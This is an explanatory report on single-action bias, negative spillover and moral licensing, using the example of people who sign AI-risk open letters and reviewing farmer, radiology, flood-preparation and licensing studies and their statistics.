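# Single-action bias and negative spillover after token responses to AI risk

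## What single-action bias and negative spillover claim

Single-action bias is the reported tendency to take one step against a worrying risk and then stop, even when further steps would be worthwhile. Negative spillover is the wider pattern in which one helpful act makes a later, different helpful act less likely. Psychologists have studied both mostly in people facing environmental problems, with mixed results. The two ideas are relevant to artificial intelligence because much of the public's concern about AI goes into acts that take a minute or two, such as signing an open letter. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI far more capable than humans until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it. The letter has 71,390 signatures according to its own page and 134,015 according to the institute's list of letters.

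Suppose a schoolteacher in Ohio, worried about AI in the autumn of 2026, comes across Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a statement that a group of popular video creators is promoting. It calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. She signs with her name, email address and postcode. The page has a link for new signatories, "What to do next", but she feels better, closes the tab and never does anything about AI again.

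She may not have made a mistake. She may have had nothing else useful to offer, or she may never have been willing to do more than sign, in which case the campaign gained a signature without losing any further help. Calling it a mistake to stop there assumes both that signing made her stop and that she stopped too soon.

### The original claim and the wider one

The psychologist Elke Weber coined the term single-action bias in 1997. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she writes that people who worry about a risk are very likely to take one action against it but much less likely to take additional steps that would protect them further. The action they choose need not be the most effective one, and it varies from person to person. Weber's examples include farmers worried about climate change and radiologists who stop searching an x-ray after finding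 one abnormality.

Weber writes that people stop after one action "presumably because the first action suffices in reducing the feeling of worry". In this worry-relief mechanism, fear prompts people to act, and any protective act relieves the fear, whether or not the danger has gone. Weber adds that this habit might have served people well when one action was generally enough to contain a danger, but serves them less well when a risk calls for several measures at once. The word "presumably" applies only to the explanation, and the observation that people take one action and stop could hold up even if that explanation turned out to be wrong.

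Galizzi and Whitmarsh (2019), in *How to Measure Behavioral Spillovers*, define spillover as the observable, causal effect of a change in one behaviour on a different, later behaviour, where both serve a common motive such as protecting the environment. This definition doesn't specify why the effect occurs. Spillover is positive when the first helpful act makes the later one more likely. The best-known case is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more willing to agree to a larger one. Spillover is negative when the first act makes the later one less likely. The usual explanation is moral licensing, in which people feel that having done something good frees them to do less. Truelove, Carrico, Weber and colleagues (2014) tried to fit both directions into one framework in *Positive and negative spillover of pro-environmental behavior*.

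*The Role of Attitude Strength in Behavioral Spillover* also counts repetition of the same act as spillover, so signing a second AI letter because one had signed the first would qualify. This report uses "spillover" only when one act affects a different one, such as when signing a letter affects whether someone then writes to a representative.

Negative spillover means that someone does less after a first act, which may be a sensible choice. Calling this single-action bias requires more evidence, because "bias" implies that doing less was not sensible.

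A token response is an easy or symbolic act, one's own or someone else's, that does little or nothing to lower the risk. *Facilitating Positive Spillover Effects* reports a suggestion that negative spillover may occur when the first act seemed too easy or demanded too little, because people then see it as poor evidence of their own motives. An easy act isn't necessarily a token one, though. Signing a petition takes a minute, but it might still matter if enough signatures persuade a government to act.

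### Four things that would have to be true

For the teacher to be a case of single-action bias as Weber explains it, all of these must hold:

- Signing lowered her worry about AI.
- Her lower worry made her less likely to act again.
- Most of the risk was still there after she signed.
- Some further action open to her would have been worth its cost.

Each could be false even if the others were true. Signing might leave her more worried if it put her on a mailing list that sent her bad news every week. Or she might calm down and keep acting out of duty or because her friends were involved. Weber argues more broadly that worry drives how people manage risks. This makes it plausible that less worry leads to less action, but that link needs to be measured separately.

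Psychology experiments can't settle whether most of the risk remains, because that depends on AI and politics. One person's signature has almost no direct effect. If letters work, they work because many people sign them. Team Human's organisers argue that governments won't act until they see how much the public cares. Even a letter that got all the attention it sought could leave nearly all of the danger in place until somebody negotiated and enforced an agreement. So a signature can be worth giving even if the remaining risk (the danger left after a measure has been taken) is still large.

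A large remaining risk doesn't by itself show that the teacher should have done more. That depends on what she could do next, what she would have to give up to do it, and how much difference it would make. If the only options were a second petition nobody would read or a career change she couldn't afford, stopping was reasonable.

Spillover experiments also give only indirect evidence about the two psychological claims. A fall in later action after signing would not show that worry relief caused it, since moral licensing or reduced guilt could produce the same fall, though *Identity and Guilt as Mediators of Pro-environmental Spillover* lists one study that found the guilt pathway and several that did not. Signing might also relieve the teacher's worry while leading her to see herself as a person who cares about AI. If the change in self-image had the stronger effect, she would do more, and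 an experimenter who counted only her later actions would record positive spillover and miss the worry relief.

### How an experiment would look for it

Galizzi and Whitmarsh recommend a design that is easy to apply to open letters. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, encourage one group to do a first act, and then measure how often each group does a second act that nobody encouraged. Suppose that without encouragement, 5% of people sign an AI letter and 10% later write to their representative, while in the encouraged group 25% sign and 9% write. Encouragement has raised signing by 20 percentage points and lowered writing by one. The drop in writing is negative spillover, and it amounts to one fewer message to a representative for every 20 extra signatures.

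Galizzi and Whitmarsh also express the result as an elasticity, the proportional change in the second behaviour divided by the proportional change in the first. Writing fell by a tenth of its usual level while signing rose by four times its usual level, so the elasticity is −0.1 / 4, or −0.025. The encouragement did net harm if a message is worth more than twenty signatures.

The calculation assumes that the encouragement changed writing only through its effect on signing, which may not be true. A message that urges people to sign might persuade them that signatures are what counts, and so put them off writing even if they never sign. In a similar case from climate research, Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* (2025) reports that people who saw content solely about personal behaviour became less likely to commit to collective action such as voting or joining demonstrations.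 Madalina Vlasceanu, one of the researchers, called these effects "negative spillovers", but on the stricter definition they are a different effect, because the messages caused them without anyone having to act first.

Galizzi and Whitmarsh also criticize how researchers measure the second act. They say that much of the literature relies on people's own reports, which correlate only weakly with what they do, and that several studies claiming spillover had measured only intentions or attitudes. Few studies checked later whether the effect had lasted. That matters for the teacher, who never acts again, because an effect that wore off within days would be much less worrying.

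### Three things that look similar

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that worrying more about one risk leaves less worry for others. Weber reports a test in which Argentine farmers who read a bad seasonal forecast came to worry more about climate and less about politics, though nothing political had changed. Single-action bias concerns several possible acts against one risk and doesn't require a competing worry. If the teacher forgot about AI because her mother fell ill, the finite pool of worry would describe her case better.

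Single-action bias differs from action bias, which is a preference for doing something over doing nothing in situations where, according to *Making Sense of Action Bias in Higher Education*, restraint or deliberation might give better results. In single-action bias, the first act may be sensible, and the mistake is stopping there. An anxious person could show both by doing the first thing available and then feeling that the matter was closed.

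Loss of interest is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Most people who get worried about something become less worried over time, whatever they do. They are also most likely to sign a letter when their worry is near its peak, after an alarming video or a bad week of news, so their worry should later fall even if signing had no effect. A survey that followed only signatories would show worry and activity dropping, and researchers could easily mistake this for single-action bias. To rule out loss of interest, they need to compare signatories with people who were just as worried at the same moment but, by chance, never got the opportunity to sign.

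### When someone else acts

The examples so far concern a person's own acts, such as the teacher's signature or the call she might have made to her senator in support of a bill. But other people take much of the action on AI risk, and the public only hears about it. The clearest example is a voluntary commitment, a company's promise about its own conduct that no law enforces. In September 2026, a coalition that included ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Senate leaders that the leading labs' recent commitments to transparency were a step forward but "ultimately only voluntary", and asked for binding standards. Two months earlier, 1,171 employees of the companies had written in *Pacing the Frontier (2026)* that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If they are right, one company could keep its pledge and most of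 the risk would remain.

A pledge might still calm the public, and people who feel calmer might stop asking for laws. Calling this single-action bias would stretch the concept, because Weber proposed it for decision makers who act against a risk themselves, and the explanation is that acting relieves them. Someone who reads about a pledge hasn't acted. If she worries less, the most likely reason is that she now believes the danger is smaller, and she could be right. If she is wrong, it would be because she overrated the pledge. The suspected effect is better called crowding out of policy support, in which a weaker measure or a voluntary act reduces support for a stronger policy. Testing it also requires a different experiment, in which researchers vary at random whether people hear about the pledge and then ask what laws they want.

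Laws can involve both a person's own action and the actions of others. A person may back a bill, but legislators pass it, and the news reaches everybody, including people who did nothing to support it. If demand for further laws drops after one passes, the cause could be either having backed the bill or hearing that it passed, and evidence about one effect is weak evidence about the other.

### Reading the numbers

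Studies of spillover use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a standardised effect size, usually written d or g. The effect size d is the treated group's average minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals differ. The g version adds a correction for small samples. Suppose people rate their willingness to campaign on AI from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2. If people who were first asked to sign a letter average 5.6 and the rest average 6.0, then d is −0.2, which researchers usually call a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the letter group would outscore a random person from the other group about 44% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

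Small effects take large studies to detect. A trial needs roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.2 with the conventional test of statistical significance. For a d of 0.03, it needs more than 17,000 in each group.

*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) averaged the results of many studies on whether doing one environmental act affects doing a second, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are mostly the bigger ones. The average effect was 0.17 on people's intentions to do a second act but −0.03 on what they actually did. Looking only at intentions would therefore suggest that good deeds modestly encourage each other, even though the average effect on behaviour was close to zero.

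Pooling studies doesn't correct for publication bias, which arises when striking results are more likely to be published than dull ones. A trial with 50 people in each group can reach statistical significance only if its observed effect size (d) is about 0.4 or larger. If the true effect were 0.1 and journals printed only significant results, every published trial of that size would overstate the effect at least fourfold, and so would their average. Analysts look for signs of this bias, for example by checking whether small studies report systematically larger effects than large ones. In spillover research, the direction of the bias is hard to predict because journals might like to print either "recycling makes people greener" or "recycling makes people lazier".

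## Farmers, radiologists and flood-prone households

Weber took her first examples of single-action bias from people at work, mainly farmers and radiologists. Later researchers looked for it in households at risk of flooding. Most of these people had something real at stake, which laboratory volunteers usually don't. But the farm and household surveys didn't randomly assign people to take a first action, so those who took one may already have been different from the rest.

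### The Illinois farmers

The term "single-action bias" comes from a survey of farmers. Weber (1998), in *Perception and expectation of climate change*, a book chapter that other researchers usually date to 1997, argued that farmers' beliefs and actions would help determine the consequences of climate change. According to NC State Economist (2017), a university newsletter, the survey covered 48 farmers in east-central Illinois. Of these, 53% expected no significant change in climate over the next twenty to thirty years, and 49% did not believe that global warming existed. Only about 25 farmers might therefore have believed in it, and the finding about single actions applies only to those who were concerned.

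Weber reports that the concerned farmers were likely to change how they produced their crops (for example, by irrigating), change how they priced them (for example, by fixing a price in advance on the futures market), or lobby the government for measures such as ethanol taxes. They hardly ever did more than one of these, although Weber thinks a combination might have been advisable. She compares their fear to a flag that warns of danger and comes down as soon as the farmer takes any protective action.

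How surprising this is depends on how common each action was, and Weber's later account gives no counts. Suppose 24 farmers were concerned, and each had a 10% chance of taking each of the three actions, independently. About six would then take exactly one action, and probably at most one would take more, even without any danger flag. If the chance were 40% instead, about ten would take one action and eight would take two or three. It would then be hard to explain by chance why almost nobody took more than one. Weber's word "likely" suggests that the true rates were closer to 40%, in which case her finding does need explaining.

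The flag is only one possible explanation, though. Irrigation takes capital, futures contracts take some financial skill, and lobbying suits people who like politics, so each action may have attracted a different kind of farmer. Worry about the climate also may not have motivated all of these actions. A farmer who fixes a price on the futures market, for example, may be worried about prices. In *Skeptical but Adapting* (2017), Midwestern farmers reported that other factors concerned them more than the climate when they made management decisions.

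The Illinois farmers who believed their region's climate was changing remembered a trend in the weather over the previous seven growing seasons, while those who believed the climate was constant remembered no change. Both groups' errors were about equally large. Farmers' beliefs may also distort their memories of why they bought irrigation equipment.

### The Argentine experiment

In *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*, Hansen, Marx and Weber (2004) looked for single-action bias among large-scale commercial farmers who belonged to AACREA, a farmers' association in Argentina. Their farms averaged about 2,400 hectares, and most grew soy, maize and wheat. The typical farmer had attended university but not necessarily finished a degree.

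In September 2002, 14 farmers and three technical advisers planned a season on an imaginary farm with twelve plots. They chose a crop for each plot and, wherever they chose maize, also a hybrid, a planting date and an amount of fertiliser. The researchers then gave them a forecast of La Niña, a Pacific climate pattern that tends to bring dry springs to this part of Argentina, and they planned the same season again. In both rounds they rated how worried they were about four risks and how much attention they expected to give to four kinds of decision. These are the farmers' average ratings, on scales with 10 at the top:

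| | Before the forecast | After the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worry: politics | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Worry: climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Worry: prices of seed, fertiliser and other inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Worry: crop prices | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Attention: dividing land between crops | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Attention: details of maize planting | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Attention: pricing the crops | 7.8 | 8.4 |
| Attention: other farm management | 7.7 | 7.7 |

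Weber's example of the finite pool of worry comes from the first two rows. Political worry fell by half a point, a drop that was significant only at the 10% level. But worry about input prices, in the third row, rose by 1.8 points, twice as much as worry about climate did, and the total of the four worry ratings rose from 28.9 to 31.3. If the farmers had a fixed amount of worry, that total should have stayed about the same.

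Hansen and colleagues add that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about climate, with correlations of −0.50 in the first round and −0.47 in the second. With only 14 farmers, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this result is suggestive at best. The study also had no comparison group that planned the season twice without a forecast, so some of the changes between rounds may have come from repeating the exercise.

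Hansen and colleagues used the attention ratings to test for single-action bias. A farmer who expects one kind of decision to take care of the problem should plan to give less attention to the others, so the bias would produce negative correlations between the four ratings. The researchers found no significant negative correlation between any two ratings, before or after the forecast. This is weak evidence against the bias, because a study of 14 people would detect a true correlation of −0.3 less than one time in five.

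The farmers' planting plans also don't show people settling on one response. After the forecast, they put maize on an average of 1.5 of the six plots on one of the two properties, down from 1.9, and the average planting date for maize moved later. They also expected to pay more attention to pricing. (The maize figures are from the tables. Hansen and colleagues describe the reverse in their text, with more maize and an earlier start.) Since these are averages, one farmer may have cut maize while another changed the date, but the group as a whole adjusted several things at once.

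Hansen and colleagues had expected to find the bias. They suggest they may have missed it because the farmers answered hypothetical questions about all four kinds of decision at the same time. In Weber's theory, carrying out a protective action reduces worry, and the farmers in the exercise had not carried any out.

This is a fair reading of the theory, but if only real actions relieve worry, surveys of what people intend to do can't provide evidence for or against single-action bias. The explanation also requires that planning a response for an imaginary farm didn't lower the farmers' worry about climate, even though a forecast for that same farm raised it. That could be true, since a plan is not much of a relief if the drought is still coming. Hansen and colleagues could have checked by having the farmers commit to one decision, then measuring their worry again before offering the next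 decision.

### Grain stores, irrigation and insurance

The support for single-action bias came from the farmers' own practices. Those who had grain storage were less likely to irrigate (a correlation of −0.52) and less likely to have ever signed up for crop insurance (−0.47). Hansen and colleagues interpret all three as protective actions against climate change, and Weber repeated both correlations two years later as evidence for the bias. The correlations look much less impressive next to the same report's table of farming practices, where 74% of farmers had storage, 8% irrigated, 83% used crop insurance, and all had used futures contracts in the 2001/02 season.

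When both answers are yes or no, the correlation depends on how many people said yes to both. The calculation takes the share who have both things, subtracts the share expected if the two were unrelated, and divides by the two standard deviations multiplied together. The lowest possible correlation occurs when the overlap is as small as it can be. For storage and irrigation the overlap can be zero, so the lowest possible value is

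(0 − 0.74 × 0.08) / √(0.74 × 0.26 × 0.08 × 0.92) = −0.50.

The published correlation of −0.52 is therefore as low as it could be, allowing for rounding and missing answers, but it depends on only two irrigators. Between 15 and 27 people answered each questionnaire, and in a group of that size, 8% can only mean two irrigators out of 24, 25 or 26. If 23 farmers answered both questions, 17 of them had storage, and neither irrigator did, the correlation comes to −0.52.

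The correlation probably rests on just two farmers who irrigated, neither of whom had a grain store. Six of the 23 farmers had no store, so two farmers picked at random would both lack one about 6% of the time. Hansen and colleagues report a probability below 1%, but the standard formula for such figures is unreliable when one of the answers is this rare. If only one of the two irrigators had owned a grain store, the correlation would have been −0.17.

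The two may also have been unusual farmers for reasons unrelated to worry. In *Agricultural Decision Making in the Argentine Pampas*, Podestá, Weber and colleagues describe irrigation as very infrequent in the region, so most AACREA members would not have irrigated whether or not they had a grain store.

The insurance figure has a different problem. The published numbers can't all be right if they describe the same farmers and the same question. If 74% have storage and 83% have insurance, at least 57% must have both, because the two shares add up to 157%, so the correlation can't be lower than −0.27. A correlation of −0.47 would be possible only if no more than about 61% of the farmers had insurance.

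The wording doesn't explain the −0.47. Hansen and colleagues correlated storage with having signed up for insurance "at some point", and at least as many farmers should have done that as were using insurance at the time, which would push the most negative possible correlation even closer to zero. Leaving some farmers out doesn't explain it either. Given the number of respondents, no more than four farmers could have lacked insurance and no more than seven could have lacked storage. The significance level they report requires at least 20 farmers, and no group of 20 with those numbers can have a correlation below about −0.37. They drew on AACREA's own databases as well as on questionnaires, so the −0.47 may come from one source and the 83% from the other, or the −0.47 may be a mistake. Either way, it is weak evidence.

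The same table shows that most of these farmers used more than one protection. All of them used futures contracts and 83% also used insurance, so at least 83% had two or more protections. At least 57% also had a grain store. The lower the correlation between storage and insurance, the fewer farmers could have relied on futures contracts alone. At the lowest correlation these shares allow, every farmer without a grain store would have had insurance, so nobody would have relied on a single measure.

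A negative correlation between two protections would be weak evidence for the bias even in a large sample, because a grain store may reduce the need for insurance. The questionnaire recorded whether farmers had storage capacity, irrigation and insurance, but not when or why they got them, so nobody can tell which came first or whether getting one protection made farmers less worried. Some may have taken over farms that already had silos. Only 38% of the farmers thought the region's climate had changed in recent years, and 36% reported that climate change had affected their decisions, so most of the silos were probably not a response to it.

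Later farm surveys have mostly covered other questions. *U.S. Agricultural Producer Perceptions of Climate Change*, by Rejesus, Mutuc-Hensley and colleagues, used 1,380 replies to a 2009 survey of crop producers in Mississippi, North Carolina, Texas and Wisconsin. The producers thought farmers were likely to respond to more extreme weather by diversifying their crops, buying more insurance, changing their leases and leaving farming. But the question was about farmers in their region generally, so someone who rated all four responses as likely may have expected four different neighbours to do one thing each. A farmer who leaves farming also no longer needs the other three responses.

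AlphaGalileo's *How farmers respond to climate-related risk* describes a more recent study in which researchers offered Michigan farmers choices between doing nothing and investing in measures such as drainage or irrigation, to estimate how much risk each farmer would accept. To test for single-action bias, the researchers would have had to give some farmers drainage first and then see whether they still wanted irrigation.

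### Missed second abnormalities

Weber's medical example is a study by Berbaum and colleagues (1991), *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*. Radiologists use the term "satisfaction of search" for missing further lesions after finding one. It sounds a lot like worry relief, since it suggests that the radiologist finds something, feels satisfied and stops.

A radiologist who misses a second lesion on an x-ray has clearly made an error, whereas it is debatable whether an Illinois farmer should have both irrigated and bought futures contracts. Looking for the second lesion takes seconds, and missing it could harm the patient. Researchers can test whether the first lesion caused the miss by showing readers the same second lesion with and without another one on the film and comparing how often they find it. Neither the Illinois nor the Argentine survey had a comparison this clean.

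However, a reader who misses a lesion may have kept searching, but less effectively. Finding a broken rib might lead someone to look for more fractures and pay less attention to a shadow on the lung. Or the first finding might take up memory and attention needed for the rest of the search. Psychologists now often call these errors "subsequent search misses", a term that doesn't assume a cause.

Cain and Mitroff (2013), in *Memory for Found Targets Interferes with Subsequent Performance in Multiple-Target Visual Search*, tested the memory explanation by having people search computer displays for more than one target. They were better at finding a second target when the first, once found, disappeared or changed to a colour that made it easy to set aside. They did no better when an ordinary distractor replaced it. Cain and Mitroff concluded that remembering the found target interfered with the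 search more than still seeing it did. These were laboratory displays, and errors in reading real x-rays may have other causes too, but even a calm searcher could make errors of this kind.

Worry relief is a strange explanation for radiologists missing a second lesion, because the danger is to the patient and finding a tumour would presumably make a doctor more worried about that patient. Looking for a second lesion also continues the same task, while the farmers chose between different kinds of action. The teacher who signs a letter about AI doesn't have to keep her signature in mind while she decides whether to call her senator, so the memory explanation has no obvious counterpart in her case. The radiology research shows that finding one problem can make people worse at finding the next, but it provides almost no support for the claim that they stop because they feel safer.

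### Households that face floods

The flood research has far larger samples. Noll, Filatova and Need (2022), in *One and Done?*, analysed survey answers from 4,688 households in the United States, China, Indonesia and the Netherlands. They asked whether households that had already taken or planned some measures were less inclined to take others, as single-action bias would predict. They found that these households generally intended to do more.

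The result for past measures matters more here. Two planned measures can go together simply because a family wants the builder to do both in one renovation, and planning shouldn't relieve worry if only real actions do. A household that has already raised its electrical sockets or bought a pump has acted. If that relieved its worry and ended its interest in flood protection, it should have had fewer plans than its neighbours.

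But such a household may have had more plans from the start. It may own its home, have savings, or have been through a flood, and any of these would make both the first measure and the second more likely. Such differences can hide even a large negative effect. Suppose half of households are keen on flood protection. A keen household has a 60% chance of taking a first measure, and the others have a 10% chance. The chances of taking a second measure are the same for households that skipped the first, but a quarter lower for those that took it, at 45% and 7.5%.

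In this example, taking the first measure makes every household less likely to take the second. A survey would still find that about 40% of households with the first measure go on to take the second, compared with about 25% of the rest. This is because 86% of households with the first measure are keen, compared with 31% of the rest. A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that one measure encourages another.

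Researchers can adjust for income, home ownership and flood experience, but a general willingness to prepare is hard to measure well, and so hard to adjust for. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a household that has already done most of what is useful has little left to plan, and its short list of intentions may look like complacency. The four-country survey does rule out the simplest account, in which people who have taken one precaution against floods mostly plan no others.

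A survey that returned to the same households every year would do better, because it could compare each household's worry and plans before and after its first measure. It still wouldn't be decisive, because a flood, for example, could both lead a family to take the measure and make them more worried. The cleanest method would be to choose households by lottery, give the winners one measure free, and compare what winners and losers bought for themselves over the next few years. But the relief that Weber describes might depend on taking the measure oneself rather than being given it.

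Wong-Parodi and colleagues (2018) report an experiment on decision aids in *Effect of Risk and Protective Decision Aids on Flood Preparation in Vulnerable Communities*. The aids were meant to help people understand their flood risk and decide how to prepare for it. They lowered people's perception of the risk, yet intentions to prepare went up.

The second of the four conditions for single-action bias in Weber's sense is that feeling less at risk makes people less likely to act again. Here, people came to see the risk as smaller but still wanted to do more about it. A plausible reason is that knowing what to do about a flood makes it seem less threatening and also makes it easier to start. If so, worry is not the only thing that gets people to act, and a campaign can reduce worry without making people less willing to act.

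The experiment doesn't test all of Weber's mechanism. Nobody had to protect their home before the researchers measured their intentions, so any relief came from information and not from having acted. Weber's argument is also about feeling less worried, which is different from judging a risk to be smaller. Stating an intention to prepare takes no effort, which is a serious limitation because Maki and colleagues found a gap between intentions and behaviour.

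## Laboratory experiments on moral licensing and perceived progress

Laboratory researchers can randomly assign who does a first good deed and then compare what everyone does next, which the farm and flood surveys couldn't do. Most of these experiments are about moral licensing. Very few researchers asked participants how worried they felt, so the results are better evidence about whether people do less after a good deed than about Weber's explanation of why.

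### What each explanation predicts

If signing the letter about AI relieves the Ohio teacher's worry, she feels calmer about AI and does less about it, but the rest of her behavior should stay the same. She should be as willing as before to give blood, and no more willing to cheat on her taxes. Worry relief also doesn't require a virtuous act. A farmer who irrigates his own fields hasn't done a good deed, so moral licensing can't explain why he does nothing more, but worry relief could.

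*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of moral licensing. In the moral-credit version, a good deed raises people's opinion of their own morality, which can leave them freer to do something worse, even in an unrelated area. A teacher who signs a letter about AI might then give less to a homeless charity. In the moral-credentials version, the deed gives people evidence of their good character, which changes how they see a later, questionable act. Having signed the letter, the teacher might accept well-paid consulting work for an AI company without feeling like a hypocrite. Her signature wouldn't help her excuse a theft, because the theft has nothing to do with AI.

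Both versions assume she is tempted by something she would otherwise resist for fear of being, or seeming, a bad person. Hardly anyone thinks badly of people who don't write to their senators, so she may not need a licence to skip writing to hers.

Perceived progress, the belief that a goal is already partly met, can reduce effort even on goals that have nothing to do with morality, such as losing weight. The effect depends on the teacher believing that the letter helped, so it should disappear if someone convinces her that the letter changed nothing. Her relief from worry might remain even then, because in Weber's account it doesn't depend on whether the act worked.

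A first act can also encourage further action, because people tend to behave consistently. According to self-perception theory, people infer what they are like partly from what they have done, so signing might lead the teacher to do more. Ferguson and colleagues note that, on this theory, a first act that took effort should have more influence than an easy one.

### A licence from an easy choice

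The first licensing experiments were about prejudice. In *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, Monin and Miller (2001) surveyed 202 Princeton students. One group first judged whether five insulting statements about "most women" were right or wrong. A second group judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject, and the rest judged none. The first group rejected an average of 4.15 of the five statements, and the second rejected 2.49.

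All the students then imagined that they ran a cement company and needed someone to negotiate with foremen on building sites. They rated whether the job suited a man or a woman better, on a scale where 4 meant no preference and 7 meant a strong preference for a man. The average was 4.8 in the "most" group, 4.3 in the "some" group and 4.5 among those who had judged no statements. Only the men showed the effect. Monin and Miller suggest that the statements may have insulted the women. They also had 39 other men rate how ambiguous the statements were, with no chance to reject them, and this had no effect on the men's later answers.

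In the second experiment, 132 students chose among five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant was clearly the strongest, and Monin and Miller varied whether this was a white man, a white woman or a black man. Students whose strongest applicant was a woman or a black man later leaned further towards a man or a white person for a different job, averaging 4.8 compared with 4.4. In a third experiment, with only 30 students, the averages were 4.9 and 4.2. The average was almost as high (4.8) when a second experimenter, who didn't know about the first choice, collected the later answer. Monin and Miller conclude that credentials work at least partly by reassuring people about themselves.

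These first acts took almost no effort. Picking the best applicant required no sacrifice from the students and showed very little about their attitudes. Monin and Miller compare it to tokenism, in which an organisation advertises its few minority employees as proof that it is fair. The parallel with token responses to AI is limited because Monin and Miller measured whether the students went on to express a doubtful preference, and didn't offer them a second chance to help.

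### Green shopping and the failed replications

Mazar and Zhong tested licensing across unrelated parts of life in *Do green products make us better people?* (2010). Some participants only looked at green or conventional products, while others shopped for them in a simulated store. They then played the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. People who had looked at green products gave 33% more than those who had looked at conventional ones, according to the magazine Scienceline, but buyers of green products gave 36% less than buyers of conventional ones.

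In a further experiment, 81 people could lie about their results on a task to earn more and could also take money they weren't owed, and green shoppers stole more. If that result is sound, it supports the credit version of licensing in particular, because feeling less worried about the environment wouldn't give people a reason to steal.

Urban, Bahník and Braun Kohlová's *Green consumption does not make people cheat* (2019) reports three attempts to reproduce the effect of green consumption on cheating, each with a different task on which people could cheat for money. The experiments, with 1,274 participants in total, found no licensing. The same researchers' *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) reports a preregistered replication of a study in which one environmental act had seemed to license neglecting another. The replication also found no evidence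 of licensing.

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin found in a well-known 2009 study that people who wrote about their own good traits then gave less to charity. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports failing to confirm this in samples of 105, 150 and 940 people. Rotella and Barclay also found no licensing in *Failure to replicate moral licensing and moral cleansing in an online experiment*. According to Ferguson and colleagues, people in that experiment who recalled a good deed gave more than people who recalled a bad or neutral one.

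The prejudice effect did replicate in a multi-laboratory project with 3,134 participants, but it was much smaller. Ferguson and colleagues put the original effect at d = 0.87 and the replication at d = 0.15. At the original effect size, a random person from the licensed group would show more bias than a random person from the other group about 73% of the time. At the replicated effect size, this would happen about 54% of the time.

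### Why the pooled estimates shrink

Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, combined 91 comparisons covering 7,397 participants and estimated an average effect of d = 0.31. The average comparison had about 40 people per group, and a study of that size would detect a true effect of 0.31 only about a quarter of the time. Blanken and colleagues also found larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, a common sign of publication bias.

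Their rules for choosing data probably raised the average too. By default, they left out experimental conditions in which the original researchers hadn't expected licensing. If a researcher predicted licensing after a recent good deed but not after a distant one, they included only the recent-deed condition. Ferguson and colleagues object that this removes valid tests that were less likely to show licensing.

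Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, reanalysed a slightly later collection of studies whose compilers had reported an average effect of 0.32. Mazar and Zhong had labelled standard errors as standard deviations, so the collection's two entries for their theft experiment gave effects of 3.2 and 3.5, when the right figure was about 0.5. The collection also included the three failed replications of the charity result with their signs reversed. After these and other corrections, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27.

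Kuper and Bott then corrected for publication bias in two ways and got quite different answers. The first method, PET-PEESE, fits a line relating each study's effect to its standard error, which is larger for smaller studies. Without publication bias, the line should usually be flat. The fitted effect was −0.05 plus 1.36 times the standard error. This gives a predicted effect of 0.36 for a study with 22 people per group (standard error about 0.3) and 0.02 for one with 800 per group (standard error about 0.05). The corrected estimate is −0.05, the predicted effect for a perfectly precise study with a standard error of zero.

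The second method, a selection model, estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published, then calculates what the average would be if they had all been published. The resulting average was 0.18.

PET-PEESE treats the whole slope as bias. It would correct too much if researchers had run small studies mainly where they correctly expected large effects, though Kuper and Bott doubt that anyone knew enough about licensing to do this. The selection model assumes a sharp cut-off at the conventional 5% significance level, but psychologists also publish results that fall just short of it. When Kuper and Bott moved the cut-off to between 10% and 30%, in what they describe as an exploratory step, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. Both of their main analyses are compatible with effects between 0.06 and 0.16, a range that includes the 0.15 from the large replication.

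In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella and colleagues (2025) collected 155 effects, 67 of them unpublished. The published effects averaged 0.26 and the unpublished ones 0.02, which helps explain why their overall average is lower than Blanken and colleagues'. To correct for bias, they averaged 36 statistical models, including versions of both of Kuper and Bott's methods. They also compared experiments by how much participants were observed.

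| Analysis | Number of effects | Average before correction | Average after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blanken and colleagues | 91 | 0.31 | no corrected average |
| Kuper and Bott | 76 | 0.27 | −0.05 or 0.18 |
| Rotella and colleagues, all studies | 155 | 0.21 | −0.02 |
| No observation | 70 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Some observation | 38 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Explicit observation | 11 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

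The last row suggests that licensing may be real when someone is plainly watching, perhaps because a good deed reassures people about how they look to others. But the 11 effects come from 546 participants, or about 25 people per group, and a study that small reaches significance only if its observed effect is about 0.57 or larger. An average of 0.65 is what one might expect if journals had published mostly studies whose effects came out large by chance. The correction adjusts for this, but with only 11 effects the corrected estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.79.

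Rotella and colleagues also provide a rough test of whether licensing works through moral credits or moral credentials. If it works through credentials, the effect should be largest when the second act is ambiguous and in the same area of life as the first. They found no reliable difference between ambiguous and unambiguous acts, and effects within one area (0.17) were about as large as effects across areas (0.23), so the results give little support to either account.

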